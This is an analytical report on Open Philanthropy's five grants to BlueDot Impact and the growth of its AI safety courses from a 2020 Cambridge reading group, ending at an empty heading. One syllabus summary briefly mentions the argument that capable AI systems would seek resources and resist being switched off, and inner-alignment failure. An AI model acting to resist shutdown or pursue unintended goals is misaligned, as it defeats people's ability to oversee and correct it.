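# Open Philanthropy's funding of BlueDot Impact and the AI Safety Fundamentals courses

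## From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact, 2020–2022

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs free online courses in AI safety (work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) and AI governance (work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI). Between June 2022 and June 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to it, all for general support rather than a named project or course. The foundation Good Ventures, which lists the same grants in its portfolio, gives the last one as $25,649,888 over three years.

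Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and other bodies pay them out. Tuna and Moskovitz provide most of the money, as Open Philanthropy explained in *Governance*, and the Good Ventures Foundation is the most common payer. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS noted in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the judgement behind a grant is largely Open Philanthropy's. The same grant can therefore appear in two lists, and adding the lists together would count it twice.

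Both organizations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control. A funder can fund research on such risks directly, or it can fund field-building, which is work to increase the number and skill of the people in a field. Open Philanthropy supported BlueDot as field-building. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists the focus area as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction"; the later budget heading is Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Field-building does good only to the extent that it leads other people to do useful work they would not have done otherwise. This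 counterfactual effect of a course or grant is hard to measure.

### The reading group

In late 2020 the AI safety community in Cambridge, England, had one regular activity, a group that read and discussed papers and blog posts. Nobody had made clear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, and interested people had nowhere else in the city to go, so the group drew people with very different backgrounds and large, haphazard gaps in their reading. Newcomers came once or twice, could not follow, and left. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas, and attendance stayed low.

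Beginners outside Cambridge were not much better off. They were usually advised to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on AI alignment (the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), or to talk to researchers. The forum's posts were unsorted, and an amateur could not tell the important ones from the half-formed ones. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask. Jamie Bernardi, a physics graduate who had worked as a machine-learning engineer and later co-founded BlueDot, had taken a slow route into the field. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for a Cambridge college magazine, Bernardi (2023) wrote that it took four years to reach the forefront of the field.

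Some people already in the field doubted that a course was needed. They had taught themselves from the original texts and suspected that serious newcomers would do the same. The organisers thought it plausible that people who taught themselves made good researchers, but replied that building a syllabus takes even very able people a lot of time, and that someone working alone may never find the most important texts.

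In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, of the student and community group Effective Altruism Cambridge, spoke with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that would introduce people to the field step by step. At first, it was meant only as an onboarding course for the reading group. Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, and by the time of the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), he was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI.

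Ngo chose existing papers, blog posts and lectures and wrote little new material, partly because he lacked time and partly because reading programmes at effective altruism university groups already worked that way. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to produce its own AI safety teaching materials and had folded. In November 2021, RAISE's organiser compared it with the Cambridge course and concluded that the Cambridge group's use of existing texts explained their different outcomes more than money, time or senior staff did.

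### Two rounds in 2021

The organisers first called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals, and it later became AI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The organisers piloted the course between January and March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups from around the world. Ngo led one cohort of five for seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. The pilot tested the readings and trained people who could later lead their own cohorts.

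Applications for a second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50. The organisers' write-up puts the total at 268 in one place and 258 in another, and one of them later recalled 230. Lockdowns may have helped, since many people were looking for things to do online. The organisers accepted 168 participants, a little under two-thirds of applicants on either of the write-up's figures, and recruited 28 facilitators, five of whom led two cohorts each. They admitted that selection was rough. The form asked open questions, such as what the applicant hoped to learn. Some people wrote at length and others wrote a sentence, and the organisers thought they had probably rejected some good candidates because their answers were short.

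To form the cohorts, the organisers ranked participants by prior knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, then split the list into batches of 15 and gave each batch three facilitators at a similar level. A scheduling program searched for three weekly times that each suited five participants and a facilitator. The organisers wanted people in each cohort to share enough background to talk to each other, which the old reading group had never managed.

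The round opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for participants who needed it. For the next seven weeks, each cohort did about two hours of reading a week and then met by video for an hour and a half. Participants who answered the later survey reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week in total. Facilitators received a guide with prompts for each session and were offered a one-hour training workshop. Researchers also gave five talks, which drew about 30 people each, and there were two social events with about ten. After the discussions ended, participants could spend roughly ten hours over four weeks on their own project.

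In October 2021, Ngo published a syllabus revised for the following round. The first half covered reasons to think advanced AI could be dangerous. Participants read about what general intelligence in a machine might mean, and then about two ways training could go wrong: designers may reward the wrong thing (a failure of "outer alignment"), or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned to pursue something else (a failure of "inner alignment"). They also read an argument that almost any goal would give a capable system reason to seek resources and resist being switched off. The second half covered proposed remedies, including training on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The final week was about governance.

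One participant from the pilot noticed that the required readings for the second week now assumed that an AGI would pursue large-scale goals. The participant had learned to question that premise only because of a reading in the earlier version. Ngo agreed that the question was important and changed a reading. The organisers raised a broader version of this concern in their list of open questions, asking whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, since theirs mainly introduced the arguments in favour.

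Governance was a smaller part of the programme in 2021. Cohorts that preferred it had a short governance reading list in place of the last three weeks of the technical course, and only three of the 28 facilitators specialised in it. It became a full track for early 2022. *AI Governance Course*, the announcement, describes an eleven-week programme with eight weeks of readings and discussion, followed by a project. The stated reason for the course was that no existing introduction to the field was both substantial and able to take large numbers of people, which closely resembles the reason for the original course.

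### What participants reported

About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, which is high for a free online course. By mid-November 83 people, just under half of those accepted, had returned the feedback form. On a ten-point scale, they rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 8.5, their facilitator at 8.4 and the readings at 7.5. The written exercises scored lowest, at 5.7, apparently because facilitators seldom brought them up in the sessions and people stopped doing them.

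Respondents put their chance of going into AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68.0% after it. The organisers called this a 10% increase, but it is a rise of about ten percentage points. They asked for both figures in the same form after the course had ended, because they were reasonably concerned that people might overstate their commitment when applying for a place. But this method has its own bias, because respondents had to recall their earlier views after seven weeks on the course, knowing what the organisers hoped to hear. They may well have remembered being less committed than they were.

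People who drifted away from the course were presumably less likely to fill in a form about it, so the respondents may not represent all participants. If all 83 answered the career question and the other 85 participants did not change, the average rise across everyone accepted would be about five points. The starting figure of 57.5% also shows that the course mostly drew people who already leaned towards the field. Any change in them would be marginal, and a statement of intent cannot establish it without later evidence of jobs taken. The 90 to 100 rejected applicants would have made a natural, though imperfect, comparison group.

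Only 15 of the 28 facilitators replied. On average, they judged that 1.5 people in a cohort of about five were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety. This is also a prediction, and it does not separate participants whom the course influenced from those who had already decided before they joined.

In the comments, one respondent expected that they would have read most of the material eventually, but thought the course had brought this forward by months or years. Another had been toying with AI safety for five years and concluded that it was not the right career for them, a useful result that would not show up in a count of new entrants. Worry about AI rose for 42% of respondents and fell for 5%, while 49% reported no change. The organisers planned to tell later participants more plainly that a career in AI safety would not suit everyone, particularly while there were so few jobs.

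### Who paid before June 2022

Open Philanthropy made its first grant in June 2022, after the two 2021 rounds had ended. Earlier funding is harder to trace, and no identified grant covers the summer round. The organisers said they had received funds to send each applicant a free book, but did not name the funder.

The most likely source was the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes mostly small grants to groups and projects in the movement. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reported that the fund paid Effective Altruism Cambridge $50,450 in the middle of 2021, but this supported ten fellows on a summer research programme about existential risk, not the course. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) recorded a larger grant that autumn of $200,000 to Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, the group's new legal entity, to rent an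 office, pay facilitators on "various fellowships" and hire full-time staff. Buck Shlegeris, one of the two managers who assessed the application, singled out AGI Safety Fundamentals as work that had been very valuable. The course was therefore a reason for the grant and probably one of its uses, though the fund did not reserve any of the money for it. The grant cannot have reached the company in time for the summer discussions, which finished in August, because the company was not formed until 30 September 2021, according to Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC*, the name it took in 2024.

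Open Philanthropy had an indirect connection even then. It had given the Infrastructure Fund $500,000 to pass on as smaller grants, according to *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*. The fund pooled that money with other donations, so it is impossible to tell whether any of it reached Cambridge.

In April 2022 Effective Ventures, a British charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, also made a grant to the Cambridge company. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) records that the company paid back £500,000 under the terms of the grant once it had found other funding. Effective Ventures did not state the grant's purpose or name the new funder. The timing would fit Open Philanthropy's grant of June 2022, but there is no other evidence that this was the new funding.

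### A separate organisation

By then the course had outgrown the way it was run. Erwan had run much of the summer round without a proper team, and considered this one of the main mistakes because it led to many of the others, including talks announced too late, cohorts that lost all their participants, and a scheduling tool that did not work for anyone in India. The Cambridge organisers were also preparing similar programmes on alternative proteins, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security, and Erwan was considering whether to admit a thousand or more people a year to the AI course or focus on the few who seemed most promising.

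Erwan, Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. Bernardi attributed the decision to sharp growth in demand and mentioned a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation without naming it. BlueDot began as a sponsored project of Effective Ventures, meaning that the existing charity held its money and handled its legal duties. BlueDot Impact Ltd was not formed until 27 June 2023, according to Companies House's *Filing history for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD*. BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes 2021 as a year of reading groups and dates the first AI safety course to 2022, which leaves out the 178 people who took part in the two earlier rounds.

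The founders said they left the Cambridge group because they wanted to work only on the courses. Effective Altruism Cambridge also ran an office, organised fellowships and looked after a local community. The new organisation would have a permanent team, take advice from teaching specialists, and help participants find something to do after a course.

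## The first four grants, enrolment and graduates' careers, 2022 to early 2025

Open Philanthropy dated its first grant to BlueDot June 2022, two months before the founders set up the organisation. The organisers had probably applied while they were still at Effective Altruism Cambridge, and Open Philanthropy then filed the grant under the name they chose later. This may also be the seed grant that Bernardi mentioned. Three more grants followed by August 2024. These are the amounts that Open Philanthropy first published:

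| Award date | Amount in pounds | Amount in dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none given | $2,009,000 | none given |
| June 2023 | £300,000 | $388,890 | none given |
| July 2023 | £1,220,321 | $1,542,364 | none given |
| August 2024 | £3,867,018 | $4,977,548 | two years |

Good Ventures lists the first grant under work "aimed at growing and empowering the EA [effective altruism] community". From 2023 it used a global catastrophic risk heading instead. Open Philanthropy recommended the first of the two 2023 grants, £300,000, in June, and Good Ventures lists the second, larger one for July. The June grant looks like money to tide BlueDot over until the July one, but neither funder explained the sequence.

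Open Philanthropy described the 2024 grant, the largest of the four, in three sentences that cover the amount, what BlueDot does and the budget heading. Its notes on the earlier grants are just as short. It published no targets, conditions or assessment of what the previous money had achieved. Outsiders therefore have to judge the grants almost entirely from what BlueDot reported about itself.

### The 2024 grant and its revision

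In mid-2024 BlueDot Impact was seeking $5 million to cover 2024 to 2026. It hoped for one donation of more than $2 million, two or three of $700,000 to $1 million, and a few smaller ones that would each fund a single round of a course. Open Philanthropy's August grant, under its original terms, covered almost all of the $5 million.

BlueDot had also considered charging participants, partly to depend less on grants, but kept the courses free. Adam Jones, who ran the alignment course, wrote in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) that the maximum prospective participants would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000. Some of those maximums were low enough to make others distrust the course. Several potentially very strong candidates, especially civil servants and students, said any fee would be a problem.

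The grant's recorded amount was later reduced by just over half. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists the original $4,977,548. The entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists $2,468,511, still over two years, with a note that the amount "was changed in February 2025". Open Philanthropy published no reason for the change. Longterm Wiki's *Ambitious Impact — Farm Animal Welfare Charity Incubator (2024)* has a similar unexplained note from July 2025, so a revision does not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong.

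Open Philanthropy may have halved the grant because it paid for only one year and planned to fund the second with new money. It recommended a much larger grant in June 2025, but nothing published connects that grant to the reduction. BlueDot Impact's timeline still lists "Raised $5M" for 2024. The four grants total about $8.9 million at the original figures and $6.4 million after the revision.

### Enrolment

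According to BlueDot Impact's timeline, enrolment grew almost ninefold in two years, from 400 participants in 2022 to 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. BlueDot's other figures differ slightly. It counted 450 applications and 342 offers for the 2022 alignment course, but the 400 may include people on the governance track, which started at about the same time. When BlueDot approached donors in 2024, it put the 2023 total at 800 and expected to train about 3,000 people in 2024.

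The figures for graduates are harder to reconcile. In its impact report for 2023, BlueDot Impact wrote that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. But the timeline figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1,300, and about 100 of those people were probably on a pilot course about pandemics. The 400 for 2022 may cover only a single course launch, which would explain some of the gap. BlueDot used "over 2,000" again in *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist*, an advertisement for a job starting in January 2025. That figure seems to have been out of date, because BlueDot had trained 3,500 people in the previous year alone.

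The annual totals of people "trained" probably count everyone who started a course, so the number who graduated would be lower. In the March 2024 alignment round, 17% of participants dropped out, according to *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). BlueDot also estimated that about 100 local groups were running their own versions of its courses, but it did not claim their members as its own.

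BlueDot has not published separate yearly totals for alignment and governance, but its plans allow a rough split for 2024. In *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, a job advertisement from that spring, BlueDot said it planned to run each of its alignment, governance and pandemics courses every four months. It also told donors that a round would train 400 students. Nine rounds of 400 make 3,600, close to the reported 3,500. If the rounds were equal in size, which they may well not have been, each course had about 1,200 students.

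The start date of the governance course is also unclear. BlueDot says it expanded into governance in 2023, but the Cambridge organisers had already announced *AI Governance Course* for early 2022. BlueDot may have meant the new governance course it designed in 2023. By early 2025, AI Safety Fundamentals also had a much shorter version. *AI Governance Fast-Track* lists six five-day rounds in January and February.

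### Running courses for thousands of people

In 2022, two people spent two weeks reading applications, and another worked full-time on logistics for three months. Participants had a fixed reading list, and facilitators had a few open-ended prompts. BlueDot did not know who was doing the reading or, for the most part, who was attending.

During 2023 BlueDot built software to host the readings, record attendance and move people between cohorts. It said it could then launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with the same number of staff. However, the 2024 plan works out at nine launches a year, and BlueDot dates monthly courses to 2025. By May 2024 it estimated that the logistics of a course took about a fifth of one person's time.

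In Jones's account of the March 2024 round, AI scored the applications, but a person still read more than a thousand of them over several days and made each decision. Participants asked to switch cohorts 1,052 times. Staff had to handle 15% of those requests by hand, and also answered about 300 emails and 250 messages. Because of a bug in new software for removing people who missed two sessions in a row, some active participants were told that they were off the course.

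A shortage of facilitators was the main limit on student numbers, and remained so as late as March 2024. In 2022 the organisers had looked for facilitators by sending last-minute messages to people they knew. BlueDot responded to the shortage by hiring Teaching Fellows, who would each lead five to ten cohorts instead of the usual one or two. The alignment fellows worked 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks and earned £4,900 to £9,600. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Teaching Fellow* offered the same terms. With six to eight students in a cohort, the fellows' pay comes to roughly £120 to £165 per student, or about a quarter of the £550 that BlueDot expected to spend on each student in 2024.

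To grow, BlueDot also had to find participants outside the circles that already knew about the course. About 60% of the people accepted in March 2024 came through recommendations, including 20% from the effective altruism community and 15% from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. LinkedIn advertising produced few participants that round and no strong ones. It worked better in June but cost £228 for each accepted applicant it brought in, according to *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024).

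Some measures of the teaching improved as the courses grew. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% in the February 2023 alignment course to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. Between the two 2024 rounds, the share whose project BlueDot rated as high quality rose from 15% to 28%, while attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because the June course was a week longer. Jones treated all these figures as proxies for the real aim of getting more capable people doing useful work, which he called "very difficult" to measure directly. He thought participants learned the material very well, but he rated the course "okay, but not excellent" on motivation and skills.

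BlueDot also could not predict very well which applicants would do best. In the March round, 14% of the applicants it had rated most highly submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of the others, and the top-rated applicants were no more likely to attend regularly. Facilitators did identify 11% of them as promising, against 5% of the others. Jones suggested that the strongest applicants were often busy people in senior jobs who saw little need for a course project. That would make the project a poor test of these applicants and leave BlueDot with few early signs of whether a course is working. Career outcomes would be much better evidence, and BlueDot has examined them in detail for its 2022 alignment course.

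### What became of the 2022 participants

Dewi Erwan, who had run that course with Bernardi, wrote up the results. The study is dated 20 May 2024 on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* and appeared on the forum LessWrong a month later as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024).

BlueDot judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 people, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when they got their place. The forms had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. To find out what the 342 were doing two years later, BlueDot searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed former participants in January 2024. It concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety more or less full-time.

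BlueDot published this as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. More importantly, 342 is the number of offers, and BlueDot kept almost no record of attendance in 2022, so some of the 123 "graduates" may have gone to two sessions or none.

BlueDot then divided the 105 additional people into two groups. In their applications, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had at least tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot claimed only to have helped these people find suitable roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career and either intended to do something else or had made no plans. BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

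This division is sensible, and more candid than claiming all 105. But Erwan described the smaller group inconsistently, writing in the body of the study that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be working in AI safety, but claiming this of all 20 in the conclusion.

### Cost per person

The course cost about £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 places. That is £7,500 for each of the 20 people whom the course may have redirected, or £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people. If "most of the 20" meant 15, the £7,500 figure would be £10,000.

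The £1,400 figure makes the course look more effective than it was, because it gives the course full credit for 85 people who already meant to enter the field. The course's effect on them depends on how much sooner they entered because of it, which BlueDot did not estimate. If each entered six months early, the course would have added about 42 years of work in total. Twenty people who would otherwise never have entered the field would add as much in a little over two years, and would keep adding more for as long as they stayed.

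The £440 may also be too low. BlueDot did not itemise it, so it is unclear whether it includes Ngo's work on the curriculum, the organisers' full salaries or their office. By BlueDot's later figures, each student cost £1,200 in 2023, when it had a permanent team and was building software. At that rate, the same results would have cost about £20,500 per redirected person and £3,900 per additional person. These figures also leave out participants' time, which would total nearly 14,000 hours if everyone finished the eight weeks at about five hours a week. Some people presumably also went on to fellowships or further training, funded by others, before they found a job.

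The larger doubt is whether the course really brought 20 people into the field. If it did, it was good value on any of these figures, since even £20,500 is less than a year's salary for most researchers.

### How much was due to the course

As in 2021, there was no comparison group, though BlueDot could have run the same online searches on the roughly 108 applicants it rejected. If a quarter of them had also been working in AI safety by 2024, the rise from 5% to 36% would be much less impressive. Jones looked up a few of the people BlueDot had rejected for the March 2024 round. Some appeared to be trying seriously to enter the field, or had already done so. He checked too few people to estimate a rate, but the checks show that people could enter the field without taking the course.

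The field was also growing quickly. Rough counts put it at about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, although the earlier count missed some organisations. ChatGPT came out ten months after the 2022 course began and made AI a subject of general concern. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute a year after that, and by mid-2024 BlueDot alumni were working there, in jobs that had not existed when the 2022 participants applied. Many people who wanted to work on AI safety in January 2022 would have found it easier to do so two years later, with or without a course. The field's growth affects the 85 most, but it could have drawn in some of the 20 too.

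If those counts are roughly right, a single round of one course had supplied more than a tenth of the entire field. That is possible, since there were few other introductions to the subject at the time, but BlueDot may also have used a looser definition of AI safety work. Identifying "signs of AI safety-motivated work" required a lot of judgement, and the person doing it worked for BlueDot, which had run the course and was about to use the result to raise money. BlueDot did not publish the survey's response rate or a breakdown of the jobs.

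The survey shares a weakness with the 2021 feedback form, because the organisers again asked about the effect of their own course. For the 20, BlueDot could at least compare the answers with career plans those participants had written before the course, which makes the claim about them the best-supported part of the study. The course probably changed at least one of their careers, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the number was five or twenty.

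### The title and the criticism

Erwan's original title described participants as "having an impact". A reader on LessWrong called this confused because it implied that 95% of participants were having no impact when they started. The study could show at most that more people now identified themselves as working on AI safety. The reader added that people could have an impact in many other ways, and that the course was good but the promotional tone made the evidence hard to trust. Another reader had thought the two percentages were results from two different years.

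BlueDot thanked them and changed the title's wording to "working on AI safety". But it made the same assumption in its appeal to donors that summer, describing the 123 as working "in impactful AI safety roles". Someone can hold a job in AI safety and achieve little, or displace another candidate who would have done it equally well. BlueDot had not looked at what any of the 123 had produced.

In the same appeal, BlueDot argued that its newer courses were far more effective than the 2022 one. The teaching had certainly become better organised, but a similar share of the 3,500 people trained in 2024 would not necessarily go on to work in the field. The 2022 participants had found the course when it was little known, and at least 103 of the 342 either already worked in AI safety or wanted to. They started in January 2022, five months before Open Philanthropy's first grant, so none of its money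 to BlueDot could have paid for their discussions. Open Philanthropy recommended the £3.9 million grant in August 2024, three months after the study came out, and did not disclose whether the results had influenced its decision.

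## The $25.6 million grant and the move beyond courses, 2025–2026

In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended its fifth grant to BlueDot, $25,649,888 over three years for general support. That is about $8.5 million a year, compared with about $2.5 million a year under the 2024 grant as first announced. The new grant is four times the total of the four earlier grants, counting the 2024 grant at its revised amount.

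BlueDot's stated purpose also narrowed, from helping people with almost any worthwhile career to getting them into a particular field. In its 2024 entry, Good Ventures described BlueDot's online courses as "aimed at helping people increase the impact of their careers". In its 2025 entry, it gave BlueDot's mission as building "the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

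Neither description binds BlueDot, because both grants were for general support. The 2025 entry is again three sentences long and contains no targets. But the size of the grant suggests that Open Philanthropy expected BlueDot to do more than expand its existing courses. BlueDot had expected to spend £550 (about $700) per student in 2024. At that price, $8.5 million a year would pay for about 12,000 students, more than three times as many as BlueDot trained in 2024.

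### Dependence on one funder

Open Philanthropy's five grants total about $32.1 million using the revised 2024 figure in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*, or $34.6 million using the original one. BlueDot Impact said in late 2025 that it had raised $34 million since 2022, and in an undated description of its courses it said $35 million. Open Philanthropy had therefore supplied more than nine-tenths of BlueDot's money based on the revised figure, or nearly all of it based on the original.

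These shares are approximate. BlueDot rounds its totals, may convert pounds at different rates, and seems to count a three-year grant in full as soon as a funder awards it. Even so, other donors are very unlikely to have given more than a few million dollars. BlueDot hoped in 2024 to attract several large donors, but it does not seem to have done so. The $35 million is weak evidence that donors in general thought well of BlueDot, since nearly all of it came from repeated decisions by one grantmaker's staff.

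By November 2026 BlueDot Impact reported raising a total of $71 million, up about $36 million. It did not name the donors, and the source of the additional money is not public. BlueDot's timeline lists $5 million raised in 2024 and $25 million in 2025 but no fundraising for 2026, when most of the rest presumably arrived. None of the post titles on its blog from April to November 2026 announces a donation either.

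Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called, is an obvious candidate for the source of the new $36 million. It was working closely with BlueDot, and in May 2026 the two organisations began several weeks of jointly evaluating applications to one of the funder's own programmes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. But this doesn't show that Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot more money. BlueDot may have become much less dependent on its main funder in 2026, or hardly less dependent at all. Coefficient Giving's share of the total has fallen to between 45% and 49% if it gave none of the $36 million, but is still well over 90% if it gave all of it.

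### New courses

BlueDot Impact replaced the AI Safety Fundamentals courses during 2025. In a post that year, it attributed the decision to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning convinced BlueDot's staff that AI was advancing quickly and that their courses left out too much.

They interviewed more than 50 experts, who disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about malicious use tended to favour central government control over the training and release of AI. Those most worried about concentrated power preferred decentralised development, together with work to make society harder to damage. BlueDot chose not to settle the matter and adopted "defence in depth", an approach from nuclear and aviation safety in which several independent safeguards each make up for the failures of the others. It proposed five layers:

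- preventing the training of dangerous AI
- detecting dangerous abilities
- constraining what AI systems can do
- helping society withstand attacks
- adapting to the economic and political changes that follow

This greatly widened the range of people BlueDot might want to train. Its list included treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders and economists, as well as alignment researchers. In late 2025 it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the world needed 100,000 by 2030. BlueDot also broadened the job of its course specialists, who would look for gaps in the field, recruit and teach people to fill them, and then help those people find work.

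Most participants now begin with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course on where AI is heading, the risks, and ways to contribute. They can then take Technical AI Safety or Frontier AI Governance, the closest successors to the old alignment and governance courses, or Biosecurity. BlueDot also planned a course called Defensive Engineering, for people building protective infrastructure, but it was not among the four courses BlueDot was advertising in November 2026.

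The format still resembles the one from Cambridge, with set readings and discussions in a cohort of about eight. Participants can take a course part-time over several weeks or in a single intensive week, and spend 25 to 40 hours on it. The 2022 alignment course took about 40 hours, so someone who has completed only AGI Strategy may have done much less than a 2022 graduate, though someone who goes on to a specialist course has probably done more.

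### Founders and fellows in San Francisco

BlueDot had five staff when it described its plans for founders in late 2025. Its *Head of Operations* advertisement, from around the same time, lists eight staff and a plan for more than 25 within a year. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. By November 2026 it had 20 staff and planned to reach 50 over the following year.

Much of the early expansion targeted people who might start organisations. BlueDot launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund. Within two months, it had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures, and had awarded $130,000 for assessing risk in AI insurance and protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. It invited a handful of the founders to spend a week working on ideas in person. BlueDot also tried choosing a problem before looking for a founder. Its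 staff spent three weeks studying stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics, conducted more than 50 interviews, and then looked for experienced entrepreneurs to take on the work.

The in-person weeks became a regular programme. According to BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week*, pairs of potential co-founders spend five days in San Francisco at BlueDot's expense and can pitch for up to $200,000. BlueDot says the 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from other funders. That suggests outsiders found some of the projects credible. But BlueDot had sought people who were already good at raising money, so the total doesn't show how much the week helped.

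The Deep Field Fellowship is for people who have already decided to work on AI full-time. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes it as eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing and food paid for, and lists the next round for February and March 2027. BlueDot has not published a cost per fellow, but it must be far higher than the cost per online student.

### From school to regranter

BlueDot has also become a regranter, passing on money from its own funders as smaller grants. By November 2026 it had awarded $12.6 million, nearly half the value of the June 2025 grant. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists four types of grant. The averages below are the totals divided by the number of awards.

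| Type | Size | Total awarded | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | $4.3 million | 1,359 | $3,200 |
| Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3 million | 84 | $63,000 |
| Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5 million | 19 | $79,000 |
| Media Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 | 11 | $73,000 |

The four totals add up to $11.9 million, about $700,000 less than BlueDot's overall figure. The difference may come from awards under earlier schemes, such as the fund for founders.

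The Rapid Grants program grew quickly. By spring 2026 BlueDot had made 77 grants, worth just over $50,000 in total. Most went to course participants and facilitators, typically a few hundred dollars for the computing they needed to test AI models or repeat published safety research. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000, and later to $20,000, and began paying for events and other community work. In *Rapid Grants*, BlueDot promises a 15-minute application and a decision in about five days. Applicants don't need to have taken a course, but people in BlueDot's community are more likely to get a grant.

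Career Transition Grants are far fewer but account for more of the money. They pay people to work full-time for a period on getting into AI safety or biosecurity. In *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot Impact asks applicants what the money would change, such as when they make the move or how ambitious it is. Their answers address the grant's counterfactual effect, but they come from people who want the grant. Recipients send weekly updates and a final report, and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. These reports could eventually give BlueDot better evidence than it has for its courses.

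Coefficient Giving runs a similar programme, but it readily pays for graduate study, while BlueDot generally does not. One past recipient of Coefficient Giving's funding, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who took a BlueDot course and then used a grant to study for a master's degree. She later interned at a research centre in Berkeley and joined the British government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving calls the course AGI Strategy, but it also says Souly has been at the institute for the past two years. She would have joined before that course existed, so she probably took its predecessor. Her career is a good example of what field-building is supposed to achieve, but the course, grant, degree and internship all contributed to it, and each organisation could count her as a success.

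Regranting also makes the money harder to trace, because BlueDot does not say which donor's money pays for which grants. Adding its awards to Coefficient Giving's would probably count some money twice. BlueDot seems to have awarded nearly all of the $12.6 million in 2026. That is more than the $8.5 million a year it would receive if Open Philanthropy spread the 2025 grant evenly, and BlueDot also had to pay for staff and courses. So the newer, unattributed money probably paid for some of the grants, unless BlueDot received much of the 2025 grant early.

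### Who counts as trained

The annual figures on BlueDot's timeline add up to 4,800 people by the end of 2024. BlueDot put the total at about 5,000 in its 2025 post on the new courses, and at over 6,000 in its advertisement for a Head of Operations late that year. Its homepage still listed "6,000+ alumni" on 20 March 2026, according to a copy that Longterm Wiki saved. BlueDot's own undated profile on the jobs site Impactpool gives over 7,000, and the total was over 10,000 by November 2026.

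BlueDot has not published an annual figure for 2025, but if the late-2025 figure was up to date, it trained between 1,200 and 2,200 people that year, well below the 3,500 of 2024. A drop would make sense because a very small team was replacing its courses, but it would mean that enrolment fell in the year BlueDot received its largest grant. Growth then resumed quickly, with the total rising by up to 4,000 between March and November 2026, though some of the rise may reflect an out-of-date homepage in March.

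BlueDot does not define "trained". It says that over 10,000 people "have taken" its cohort-based courses, which seems to exclude people who were accepted but didn't take part and people who took only its self-paced introduction of about two hours. The count may still include people who didn't finish. If 17% dropped out, as in the March 2024 alignment round, about 8,300 of the 10,000 would have finished.

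People who take more than one course may also inflate the total. The running total for 2024 is close to the sum of the annual figures, so BlueDot may count a person again each time they enrol. Such repeat counting would matter more now that BlueDot recommends taking AGI Strategy before its other courses.

### The 25% placement claim

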